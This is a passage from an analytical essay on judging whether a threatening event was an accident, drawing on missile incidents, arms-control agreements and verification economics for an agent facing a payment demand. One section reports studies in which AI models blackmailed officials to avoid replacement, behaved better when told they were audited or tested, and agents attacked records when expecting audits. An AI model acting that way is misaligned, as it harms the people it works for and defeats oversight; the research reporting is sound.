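On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew more than 120 kilometres into Pakistan and landed near Mian Channu, according to The Diplomat's *The Many Unanswered Questions About India’s Missile Accident* (2022). It was the first time one nuclear-armed state's cruise missile had landed in another, as the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* notes. Eurasia Review's *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, an opinion article critical of India, puts the start of the incident at 6:43 pm and the landing at 6:50 pm, which left Pakistan at most about seven minutes to respond while the missile was in the air.

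During the missile's flight, Pakistan's air defences could see a single fast object and no sign of a wider attack. After it landed, the Pakistanis could also examine the wreckage. The missile carried no warhead and hit no civilians or military targets, and Pakistan didn't fire back (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).

After firing a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, India said nothing for two days. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reports that Pakistan's military announced the incident first, and that India then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". The two countries had already agreed to investigate accidental airspace violations promptly and to inform the other side's air force headquarters without delay. They also had a military hotline, which India apparently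 never used, according to media reports cited by South Asian Voices. An admission on the first evening, when Pakistan might still have kept the incident quiet, would have been better evidence of good faith than one on 11 March, when the incident was already public and India had little left to hide.

Pakistan called India's response inadequate and demanded a joint investigation (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*). India held its own inquiry instead. It had first blamed a technical fault, but in 2024 its air force told a court that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached while moving it (The Express Tribune, *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*). Some Pakistani analysts still believe that India fired the missile on purpose to test how quickly Pakistan would react, according to the EurAsian Times' *India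 Fired BrahMos ‘On Purpose’ To Test Pakistan’s Reaction Time*.

India could have staged this accident more easily than the Americans could have staged Petrov's. A state that wants to measure how quickly its neighbour's defences react needs only to fire one unarmed missile and blame a careless crew. The best evidence against this theory is that the incident did India more harm than such a measurement was likely to be worth. India dismissed three air force officers, conceded in court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, and showed the world that it had lost control of a missile.

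The change in India's story is weaker evidence of a lie than it may appear. People often misunderstand their own accidents at first. In its early reports on Maultsby, the Pentagon blamed trouble with a gyroscope, but he blamed the northern lights. A target that disbelieved everyone whose first explanation was wrong would reject many genuine accidents, and it could still be fooled by a liar whose prepared story never needed correcting.

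### The airliner that Iran thought was a warning

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter diving towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. They fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

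Iran then had to decide whether the Americans had made a mistake. Nearly all the evidence of a mistake came from the United States, which had an obvious reason to claim one, and its first account was wrong on important points. American officials said the plane had been descending outside the commercial air corridor, but the Navy's own inquiry found it had been climbing inside the corridor. In 1992, American officials acknowledged the ship had been in Iranian waters. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Many Iranians concluded that the attack was deliberate.

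About two weeks after the shooting, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq. Historians commonly count the shooting among the reasons, because some Iranian leaders saw it as a sign that the United States was ready to join the war on Iraq's side. But historians usually give more weight to Iraq's victories that spring, its use of chemical weapons and the exhaustion of Iran's economy.

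This is the reverse of a feigned accident. The Americans didn't mean the shootdown as a threat, but some Iranians treated it as one, and it may have helped produce a result that Washington wanted. A government in that position has mixed incentives, because proving its mistake would reduce the other side's fear as well as its anger. The United States had shown similar suspicion in 1983, when Soviet forces mistakenly shot down the Korean airliner and it condemned a "massacre", as Russia Matters recalls.

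### Which evidence came in time

In the four episodes that involved a possible attack on a nuclear power, officials had very different amounts of time to decide, but no explanation from the other side reached the people who needed it in time.

| Episode | Time to respond | When the other side explained |
|---|---|---|
| Stray U-2, 1962 | About 75 minutes | The next day |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Minutes | Never, since it had launched nothing |
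| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | About 10 minutes | Weeks earlier, but the radar crew didn't know |
| Indian missile, 2022 | About 7 minutes | Two days later |

Officials had to rely on their own sensors and on what they already believed about how an enemy would attack. This was enough to show that no attack was under way in 1983 and 1995, but probably not in 1962. Soviet fighters tried to shoot Maultsby down and failed because he was flying too high, so the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that anyone recognised his mistake.

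The sender's explanation matters more once the immediate danger has passed and the target is deciding whether to retaliate, demand compensation or trust the sender again. It is most persuasive when the target can check part of it, as Khrushchev did with the weather at Sakhalin, or when the sender loses something by giving it. An agent facing a 24-hour deadline has more time than any of these officials, so it could ask the contractor for an explanation and check the answer before the records are at risk.

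These episodes are also a biased sample because they are famous as narrow escapes, while historians are likely to record an accident that starts a war as one of the war's causes. The bombing of London in 1940 and the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964 both ended badly. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes how two American destroyers spent hours in the Gulf defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that never happened. Their crews had sensors too, but misread them. The United States bombed North Vietnam in response to the supposed attacks, and Congress authorised the president to use force.

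Even without this bias, four peaceful outcomes would be weak evidence that states judge accidents well. If every such incident had a 10% chance of starting a war, all four would still end peacefully about 66% of the time. Stanford's research centre CISAC makes a similar point in the title of its article on the Indian missile, *Not much happened after India’s accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan—this time*. Successful deception also biases the record, because a feigned accident that nobody exposed would appear as a real one. Historians know about the false weather flight of 1960 because the pilot survived.

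### Agreements that make accidents easier to believe

Explanations tend to arrive late, so states have tried to set up faster ways to send them. During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev's message reached Washington faster by public radio than through diplomats, and Kennedy answered the broadcast before he had the official text. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. A hotline can deliver an explanation within minutes, but it can't show that the explanation is true, and it only helps if somebody chooses to use it, as India's silence in 2022 showed.

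The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971 with the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, and to do everything it could to disarm or destroy the weapon. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other side. Destroying one's own missile in flight is much better evidence of an accident than an apology alone, because it ends the danger and gives up whatever the missile might have achieved.

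A separate agreement in 1988 required at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-based ballistic missile, including its launch and impact areas. Radar crews can compare what they see with the notice. The agreement also makes an unannounced launch more suspicious, so it is useful only if notices are reliably sent and passed on. Norway sent its notice, but it wasn't passed on within the Russian government. India and Pakistan have exchanged notices of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles like the one that landed near Mian Channu.

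Captains have long made decisions at sea, far from their governments, and other navies can't always tell whether a captain is following orders. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships and set up regular consultations. Clear rules help navies distinguish accidents from hostile acts, because when a ship that normally obeys the rules breaks one, the breach needs an explanation.

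Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS (2021), proposed a similar agreement for military systems that make some decisions without a human. If an autonomous vessel fires on another country's forces, the victims may not know whether the vessel's government ordered the attack, its software malfunctioned, or it followed instructions that no longer suited the situation. Its owners may also be unable to call it back if they have lost contact. Horowitz and Scharre point out that human forces cause some of the same problems. The Battle of New Orleans took place after negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news hadn't reached the troops.

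The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around foreign forces, and could include a hotline for incidents. Other countries can't inspect the software, but they can see whether a vessel follows the rules. States could also agree that autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon, so a vessel firing first would be either a malfunction or a violation. Similar agreements have a mixed record, however. American and Chinese forces still had dangerous encounters after agreements in 1998 and 2014. Horowitz repeated the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which notes that sixty countries have endorsed a more general declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

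CNAS also considers marking autonomous vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals, so that others know when a machine is making the decisions. But marking would be optional, and a government could mark a vessel that its officers were steering by remote control. Horowitz and Scharre warn that markings would be believable only if states had strong incentives to use them truthfully. If other navies treated marked vessels more leniently when they came too close, a government planning a provocation would want to mark its vessel.

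## Designing a check that fakers cannot profitably pass

Evidence of an accident is convincing only if a faker would lose by copying it. An operator who wants an accident exemption therefore has to make faking unprofitable, which depends on how often fakes succeed and what the faker loses when they fail.

### When faking stops paying

Suppose an extortionist spends *k* on staging a false billing fault. He gains *g* if the agent believes him and loses *L* if it refuses. Let *p* be the pass rate, the probability that the agent's check accepts a feigned accident as genuine. His expected profit is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *k*, so faking loses money when

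*p* < (*k* + *L*) / (*g* + *L*).

*L* is whatever a refusal costs him on top of the staging. It could be the $500 he spends on erasing the records, a deposit he forfeits, or a fine multiplied by the chance that he has to pay it. The pass rate must stay below these limits:

| Loss if refused | $1,000 demand, $50 staging | $1,000 demand, $5 staging | $10,000 demand, $50 staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
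| $500 | 37% | 34% | 5% |
| $4,500 | 83% | 82% | 31% |

If a faker has nothing to lose, a check must reject more than 95% of fake $1,000 demands to deter him. If he would lose $4,500, rejecting one in five is enough. Adding a penalty can therefore deter fakers more than making the test more accurate. A penalty also remains effective when fakers cut their costs. An extortionist who stages one fault and uses it on ten firms spends only $5 on each. This cuts the share of fakes that a check can let through and still deter him by a factor of ten if there is no penalty, but hardly changes it if there is one. Larger demands lower that share in both cases, so an exemption should have a maximum payment.

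The relevant pass rate is that of the best fake an extortionist can produce, because he won't use a worse one. That rate also has to stay fixed. In the three-move game, punishing fakers didn't reduce the number of fakes, because the target became more lenient in response. An operator can prevent that by setting the check in advance.

A penalty deters fakers only if they are the ones who pay it. The contractor could leave a $4,500 deposit when it signs the contract, and forfeit it if the agent rejects a claim. But an extortionist posing as the contractor would be risking the contractor's money, so the agent must first confirm who is making the claim. Honest contractors also lose the deposit when the check wrongly rejects their claims. If that happens to one genuine claim in ten, the deposit costs an honest contractor an average of $450 per reported fault. With a much larger deposit, the contractor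 might prefer not to report faults.

### What a working check is worth

Suppose the chance of an accidental threat in a given year is 0.05%. A refuse-all policy costs the firm $500 a year on average. If the check recognises 90% of accidents and fakers stay away, the firm loses its records only in the remaining 10%, and its expected loss falls to about $50 a year. Paying in the recognised cases adds an average of 45 cents a year. Paying everyone would cost about $1,000 a year if it attracted one demand every year.

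The saving of about $450 a year also limits what the firm should spend on the check. An investigation made only when a claim arrives can be expensive, because at this accident rate a $10,000 investigation averages just $5 a year. A separate log costing $2,000 a year to run isn't worth it for one firm, but several of the contractor's customers could share it.

### Random audits

Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a borrower whose income others can see only through a costly audit. If audits can't be random, then under the best contract the borrower pays a fixed sum when he does well and is audited only when he does badly, much like an ordinary loan with bankruptcy. Insurance deductibles work similarly, because insurers don't have to investigate small losses. An agent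 can likewise investigate only senders who ask for leniency over sums large enough to justify checking.

Townsend then showed that random audits can be better than certain ones. If an audit leaves a liar with nothing, certain audits make lying much worse than honesty, so the lender can skip some and save their cost without making lying tempting. With a harsh enough penalty, audits can become very rare, but some are still needed to deter lying. In the running example, suppose an audit always exposes a fake and the agent accepts every claim it doesn't audit. It must audit more than 95% of claims if fakers have nothing to lose, but only a little over 17% if they would lose $4,500.

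Townsend assumes that audits never make mistakes. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), which uses exam grading as its example, finds that unreliable checks make honesty much harder to secure. Honesty can still be secured if the examiner can give negative grades, which, like the forfeited deposit, leave a liar worse off than if he had claimed nothing.

Audits also have to continue after they succeed. If they deter every faker, every claim the agent investigates will be genuine, so it will have little reason to spend resources on the next investigation. Software that cannot skip an audit avoids this problem.

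The choice of what to audit affects what people disclose. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested five language models that had to report how much various factors mattered. Under "proportional auditing", the models more often reported that a factor had no influence when it did. The paper recommends removing the incentive to hide things instead of trusting models not to act strategically. If an agent investigated only the faults that contractors described in detail, contractors would soon give less detail.

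### Claims that only some parties can make

Fakers cannot produce some kinds of evidence, however much they are willing to risk. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) distinguishes partial verification, which rules out some false claims altogether, from probabilistic verification, which catches liars some of the time. In scheduling, for example, someone may be able to pretend to be slower than they are but not faster.

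*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies tests that claimants pass with some probability, which is what the pass rate measures. In its model, the claimant makes a claim, the examiner chooses a test in response, and the truth determines the claimant's chance of passing. The paper works out when each kind of claimant has a test that is best at screening out all the others. An agent should similarly fit the test to the claim. A contractor that blames a new software release should have to produce the release, and one that blames a wrong address should have to name the intended recipient.

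Economists usually look for rules under which everyone does best by telling the truth. By a result called the revelation principle, the rule-maker can do as well with these rules as with any others if anyone can claim anything. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) identified when the principle still holds under partial verification, where what people can claim depends on the truth. They required that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) calls this the Nested Range Condition.

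When the condition fails, the best check may reward a harmless lie. Suppose an extortionist can pass for a reseller of the contractor's services, and a reseller can pass for the contractor by forwarding the contractor's signed log, which the extortionist can't get. If the agent pays anyone who claims to be a reseller reporting a fault, the extortionist will make that claim too. If it pays only senders who claim to be the contractor and supply the log, genuine resellers can still get paid by posing as the contractor, but the extortionist can't. The operator should therefore ask for whatever genuine claimants can obtain and fakers can't, even if some honest claimants have to overstate who they are. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule of this kind is computationally hard in general, even with only two outcomes, such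 as paying and refusing.

### When better information weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that more evidence can encourage fakers rather than deter them. In its model, several potential attackers face a defender who receives an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was responsible, so she can miss an attack, blame the wrong party or react to an attack that never happened. She gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one.

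All of these mistakes have happened. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or local sabotage. American authorities say that Russian military hackers made their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. The same year, the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the intruders were testers working for the party's Michigan branch.

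Baliga and his co-authors prove that four kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence:

- The defender detects more attacks and always identifies who made the newly detected ones.
- She detects more attacks in general, and her ability to identify the attacker doesn't change.
- She has fewer false alarms.
- She misses attacks that she would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party.

The result on false alarms supports an accident exemption. An agent that mistakes fewer genuine accidents for fakes can be more confident that the notices it still suspects are fake, so it can refuse them more firmly.

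Detecting more attacks can also backfire if their source is hard to identify. In an example with two attackers, the defender starts to detect all of the first attacker's attacks, but a third of them look like the second attacker's work. She is then never sure enough of the source to retaliate against either. The first attacker used to attack at 80% of his opportunities and the second at 50%, but now both attack at every opportunity.

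Refining a signal that was already strong enough to justify retaliation can also backfire. In a second example, an alarm sounds after three quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. The only potential attacker attacks with probability one quarter, and the defender retaliates after two thirds of alarms. She then learns to recognise a snippet of code that proves his guilt, and finds it in a quarter of his attacks. An alarm without the snippet is now weaker evidence of an attack, so she retaliates after only a third of such alarms, and the probability of an attack rises to one third. An agent that learned to spot the traces of one forging tool could make the same mistake by trusting every notice without them.

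The defender in these examples decides how to respond after seeing the evidence. If she can commit to a response in advance, every attacker attacks less. The best commitment may be to retaliate less often after an ambiguous signal, because such a signal is more likely to be a false alarm once attacks are rarer. Giving her the option of a milder punishment can weaken deterrence, because she will be tempted to use it whenever she is unsure. For example, an operator who lets the agent return half the deposit in doubtful cases lowers *L* for every faker who can create doubt.

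### Telling AI models about audits

The faker may be an AI agent, which might not respond to audits as a human extortionist would. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether a stated audit probability deters AI models from blackmail. It reused a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models working for a fictional company sometimes blackmailed officials to avoid being replaced. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, gave an audit probability of 0, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. As the probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models, and the models referred to the probability more in their written reasoning. Warning the models that engineers would lose their jobs, or that other copies of the agent would be shut down, made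 no consistent difference.

Another condition used a prompt stating that the scenario was a test of the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4 hardly changed, R1 blackmailed somewhat less, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much as it did under a high audit probability. At least some of the deterrence may therefore come from models behaving better when they think somebody is watching, rather than from weighing the odds.

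Other models respond differently. *From 8B to Frontier*, posted in May 2026, tested 22 models. In some runs, models were told that a compliance team would review their actions, and in others that no human would. GPT-4.1 blackmailed 24 percentage points less often under review, but DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs with review and 98% without it. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs under every condition, so there was almost no blackmail to deter. The announcement of a review may also have worked as a hint to behave well. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs under review, but in only 9% when its instructions told it not to jeopardise human safety.

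A firm can't write the instructions for an extortionist's agent, so it can only publish its audit rate and hope that the agent or its operator reads it. Neither study tested this approach or gave the models a chance to fake an accident.

### What to ask for, and how each item could be forged

The operator should decide what would count as proof before any claim arrives. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if four things are settled before any verdict: the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "It was a software fault" settles none of these. "Release 7.2 sent every final notice on 4 March without any instruction from staff" is much better, because the operator can name the records that would settle it: the contractor's release log, the email provider's delivery log and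 the firm's own access log. Under Zhao's decision rule, one proven exception contradicts such a claim, while supporting it requires evidence covering every notice. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is "undecidable".

The contractor could send a digital fingerprint of each software release and its test results to an outside timestamping service. After a fault, the agent can confirm that the release it is examining existed beforehand. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this method to Haber and Stornetta's work on linked timestamps. A faker could submit dozens of conflicting bug reports and later reveal only the one that fits the fault. If the service numbers every submission, the agent can ask to see them all. A faker who plants a single real bug is harder to catch, but the bug will probably affect other customers too, and some of them may have noticed it.

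A check can use logs that the claimant cannot alter. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it from the beginning, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that this can be detected only if an outsider holds an earlier fingerprint to compare. Others therefore still have to trust a contractor that runs its own tamper-evident log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out about such logs in general.

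Leaving events out is the easier way to falsify a log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log with outside fingerprints, states that the design doesn't guarantee every event is logged. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log passes every test and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. Only a second record, written by somebody else, reveals the omission. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged them all.

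Few AI agents have a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote the record. The best reader in its tests noticed only half of the alterations. An agent built with one of these frameworks would need a second record to prove that it had caused an accident.

Announcing an audit can make matters worse if the claimant can reach the records. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the model, agents attack when they expect an audit, can reach the records and think they might escape detection. Putting the records out of reach removes this danger, however likely the agents think they are to escape detection.

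The agent can seek independent confirmation by calling the contractor on a number it already had and asking other customers whether they received the same notice. A fault in shared software usually affects many customers, whereas an extortionist may have targeted only one. Suppose each of two checks recognises 95% of genuine accidents and passes 20% of fakes. If their errors are independent, requiring both still recognises about 90% of accidents but passes only 4% of fakes, just below the 5% limit for a faker with nothing to lose. If the same fakes fool both checks, 20% still pass.

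A faker will try to control both sources the agent consults, by bribing an employee, taking over a contractor's email or posing as other customers. The agent should choose whom to ask, use contact details that didn't come from the claimant, and question each source separately. People repeating a prepared story may agree about the main event but differ on details they didn't expect to discuss. Sources that share a supplier, a network or an owner should count as one.

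A history of similar faults is some evidence of an accident, because a billing system that has sent false notices before is more likely to have sent another. But a faker can copy a fault that is publicly known. Baliga and colleagues find that when one attacker can imitate others, it prefers to imitate those that are more aggressive, easier to identify or easier to imitate. By the same reasoning, a faker would copy the best-known fault of the least reliable contractor, because a suspicious notice from that contractor would surprise nobody.

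A copied notice may repeat an error that the contractor has since fixed, or include a technical detail that appeared in press reports but not in the original notices. A sudden increase in faults after the operator publishes its exemption is another warning sign. Even a genuine history of faults can count against the claimant, since a contractor whose faults keep recurring may be saving money on tests because its customers pay for the failures. The operator can limit how many accidents it will excuse from the same source.

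**The claimant can give up the money gained from the accident.** A contractor that made an honest mistake has no reason to keep the $1,000. If it irrevocably gives up the money before the agent decides, *g* falls to zero, and even a faker with a perfect fake loses what it spent on staging. Giving up part of the payment also helps. A faker who can keep only $100, spends $50 on staging and has nothing else to lose must succeed more than half the time to profit.

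A faker's most obvious move is to promise to refund the money later. That promise is worthless unless somebody the agent trusts holds the money or can enforce the refund. A subtler faker gives up the payment but keeps something else, such as a password he obtained during the investigation or knowledge of how the firm reacts. Some Pakistani analysts think India fired its missile to learn how Pakistan would react. The agent should therefore list everything the claimant could have gained from the event, including information, and check whether he still has it. The agent needs this evidence less if its response gives a faker nothing in the first place.

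### Whether to publish the test

A check can't deter fakers who have never heard of it, and honest contractors need to know which records to keep. But publishing every detail shows fakers what to forge. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the examples in which better information backfires depend on attackers knowing how good the defender's information is. An improvement that the defender keeps secret can only help her, though Baliga and colleagues think it unrealistic that attackers would remain completely unaware of it.

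The operator can publish the kinds of evidence it requires, the penalty and the audit rate, but it should choose at random which claims to audit and which sources to contact, and keep those choices secret. Fakers who learn the rules still can't predict the random choices, whereas a secret test may stop working as well once they discover it. Suppose the agent rejects 97% of fakes only because fakers don't know that it compares the notice's time zone with the contractor's. If the pass rate rises from 3% to 30% once they find out, fakers with nothing to lose will start to profit. The operator should therefore estimate the pass rate as if fakers knew everything except the random choices.

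Publishing results also matters, because a firm that quietly rejects fakes protects itself but does little to discourage the next one. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* notes that agents who see others attack for days without consequence would expect less detection, so deterrence weakens unless detection is sometimes real and visible.

### When time runs out

Zhao's "undecidable" is a sensible verdict for an auditor, but an agent has to pay or refuse before the deadline. If it pays whenever it hasn't finished checking, an extortionist will set a ten-minute deadline and pass almost every time. The agent should therefore refuse by default. Excusing only delays that the claimant didn't cause, such as a widespread network failure, is safer than excusing all of them, but a faker could wait for such a failure.

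Refusing by default loses money when the accident is genuine. If slow replies meant the check recognised only 70% of accidents, the expected loss would rise from $50 to $150 a year, still far below the $500 under refuse-all. Preparation can reduce this loss. Comparing a release with its stored fingerprint takes seconds and calling a known number takes minutes, so the agent should do both before it contacts other customers. It should also ask for more time, because a contractor that has made a mistake will normally be glad to stop the deletion if it can, whereas an extortionist benefits from the rush. When a case ends without a verdict, the operator also learns which record to obtain before the next one.

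### When to have no exemption

An operator can estimate the pass rate by hiring people to stage fakes and counting how many succeed. Fewer trials are needed when fakers face a larger penalty, because the check can then tolerate a higher pass rate. For a $1,000 demand that takes $50 to stage, the limit is 5% if the faker faces no penalty, and it takes 59 rejections in a row to be 95% confident that the pass rate is below it. If penalties raise the limit to 37%, seven rejections are enough, and at 83%, two are. A penalty therefore makes a check easier to test as well as to design. But the trials are informative only if the hired fakers are as skilled as real ones.

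If fakers can really erase the records, 95% confidence isn't enough, and the operator needs a pass rate well below the limit. Suppose the pass rate is 40%, slightly above the 37% limit for an extortionist who would spend $500 on the erasure. He expects to make only $50 from a fake, but the firm expects to lose $600,400, because the agent refuses six times in ten and he then destroys the records. The exemption saves about $450 a year, so it is worth having only if the chance of attracting such a fake is below about one in 1,300 a year.

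Harmless copies are less dangerous but harder to deter. An extortionist with no access to the records loses nothing by failing the check, so a 20% pass rate would attract him even though it deters one who would have to pay for an erasure. Each copy would cost the firm $200 on average, and the exemption would still break even with about two a year.

The case for refusing everything is strong when nobody can estimate the pass rate, which is likely if the claimant is anonymous, all the records come from one source, or AI tools are quickly making forgeries cheaper and better. By refusing, the firm accepts a known loss of $500 a year instead of risking a much larger one. The argument weakens as accidents become more common. At an accident rate of 5% a year, refusing everything costs $50,000 a year, and a check that recognises 90% of accidents saves about $45,000 of that. The exemption is then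 worth having unless the yearly chance of attracting a destructive fake exceeds about 7%.

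## Responding to an accident without rewarding threats

Checking whether an accident is genuine matters most when the agent must either pay the sender or lose the records. Often it can instead copy the records, have an engineer repair the fault, or put the money where the sender can't withdraw it. These responses limit the harm from a genuine accident and give little or nothing to a sender who faked one, so the agent has less need to tell the two apart.

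### Protection without payment

The message in the running example gives the firm 24 hours. If the agent uses that time to copy the records to a system that neither the contractor nor an extortionist can reach, an erasure costs the firm only what it takes to restore them, say $2,000. If the firm would face a 20% yearly chance of extortion if it paid, then by the break-even formula it should refuse every demand unless harmful accidents happen more than about once in six years, compared with once in 5,000 years without a copy. If restoring the records costs less than $1,000, the agent should refuse even a demand that it knows comes from a genuine fault.

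It is better to back up records routinely than in an emergency. At an accident rate of 0.05% a year, refusing everything costs the firm an average of $500 a year without a backup and $1 with one. A good check saves about $450 of that $500, but somebody has to run it, and people faking accidents can study it. A backup works the same way whoever sent the message and whatever they wanted. It doesn't help against a threat to publish the records, because a second copy can't make them secret again.

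Repairing the fault also keeps money away from the sender. The firm could hire an engineer to stop the deletion, even for more than $1,000, and a sender who faked the accident would earn nothing from the fee unless he had recommended the engineer. Bank fraudsters use a similar trick when they warn customers that their accounts are under attack and give them a "safe" account number. The agent should therefore choose the engineer and where to store the copy without the sender's help.

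The third option is escrow, in which an independent party holds the money until it is clear who should have it. The firm and the contractor could agree in their contract that a deposit in escrow stops any deletion. If the billing software fails, the agent deposits $1,000, the records survive, and the firm gets its money back once the contractor confirms the fault. An extortionist who copies the notice gains nothing from the deposit, so faking is unprofitable at any pass rate. Escrow also lets the agent investigate for months after the deadline instead of hours before it. It won't save the records from an extortionist whose own program accepts only real payment, but a firm that refuses deliberate threats has already accepted that loss.

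These measures fail against someone who wants disruption rather than money. If an emergency copy takes staff away from $2,000 of other work, a rival could cause that loss every week by sending false notices that cost $10 each. Continuous protection is safer here too, because an alarm then triggers no extra work.

### Giving in with a calculated probability

When the agent can't protect the records, it can still pay some of the time. Yudkowsky worked out a rule for this in a work of fiction, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the responder rejects every offer below a fair $5, nobody has a reason to offer less, but an honest disagreement about fairness leaves both players with nothing. Yudkowsky's responder accepts an offer of $4 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer keeps $6 each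 time it is accepted, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would have kept by making a fair offer. An unfair offer might be an honest mistake, so the responder rejects it only often enough to make it less profitable than a fair one.

Samin applies the rule to threats. In his version of Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gains 5 if the other driver swerves and loses 100 if they crash. A fair arrangement would have given him 2. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave him worse off, on average, than the fair arrangement would have.

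The extortionist in the running example risks much less, and he profits if the agent pays more than one time in three. Paying slightly less often than that deters him and cuts the firm's expected loss from a genuine fault by about a third without any verification. The limit depends heavily on the size of the demand:

| Demand | The agent must pay less often than | Firm's average loss from a genuine fault at that limit |
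|---|---|---|
| $100 | 83% | $167,000 |
| $1,000 | 33% | $667,000 |
| $10,000 | 5% | $953,000 |

The rule works best for small demands backed by threats that are expensive to carry out. A faulty notice asking for an ordinary fee may well fit that description, but so would a carefully faked notice.

All these figures assume that a refusal costs the sender $500. Against someone who copies the notice for $10, the limit falls to 1%, which makes almost no difference to the victims of real faults. The operator therefore has to know the payoffs of whoever could produce the same message at the lowest cost. Otherwise, the agent has to fall back on Samin's advice to refuse outright.

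Repeated demands can also exploit the rule. Suppose the extortionist can send three notices before he has to erase anything, and the agent makes a new random choice each time, with a 33% chance of paying. He then has a 70% chance of collecting, and his average profit is about $550. The agent can prevent this by making one random choice for all demands concerning the same records. The rule is harder to protect in bargaining. A proposer could offer $1 out of $10 and fall back on a fair split if the responder refuses, which would earn him about $7.20 on average. Samin would reject every offer before the other side's last possible one and apply the rule only to that one. But a second offer can be honest, for instance when a contractor corrects a wrong amount in its first notice.

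An agent can combine a check with random payment, but both will pay some fakes, and the total must stay within the agent's limit. If the agent must pay fewer than one in three fakes and its check already passes one in five, it can randomly pay fewer than one in six of the claims that the check rejects. A check is the better way to use that limit, because it might recognise 90% of genuine accidents while passing 20% of fakes, whereas paying a third of all claims at random helps only a third of the victims.

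### Penalising faults that everyone knows are innocent

If a firm and its contractor will deal with each other for years, the firm can pay to save its records today and respond to the fault later by cutting the contractor's fee or ending the contract. Penalising a contractor for something everyone accepts was an accident seems unfair, but without the penalty, the contractor might stop trying to prevent accidents.

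*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines this problem in a model of a cartel. Each firm agrees to produce less than it would like, which keeps the price high. The firms can see the market price but not one another's output, and the price falls both when a firm produces more than agreed and when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

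In equilibrium, no firm cheats by overproducing. Every firm can work out that the others have no reason to cheat, so from a low price it can conclude only that demand was weak. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without consequence, and the belief that nobody cheats would soon be false.

This is expensive. Let *n* be a firm's profit in a normal week, *w* its profit in a week of price war, *F* the chance that a normal week triggers a war and *m* the number of weeks the war lasts. For firms that care about future profits almost as much as present ones, Green and Porter's formula reduces to an average weekly profit of

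*w* + (*n* − *w*) / (1 + *mF*).

Green and Porter give an example in which a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting each week and lasts ten weeks, close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. The firms lose a fifth of their gains from collusion to these wars, even though none of them has cheated.

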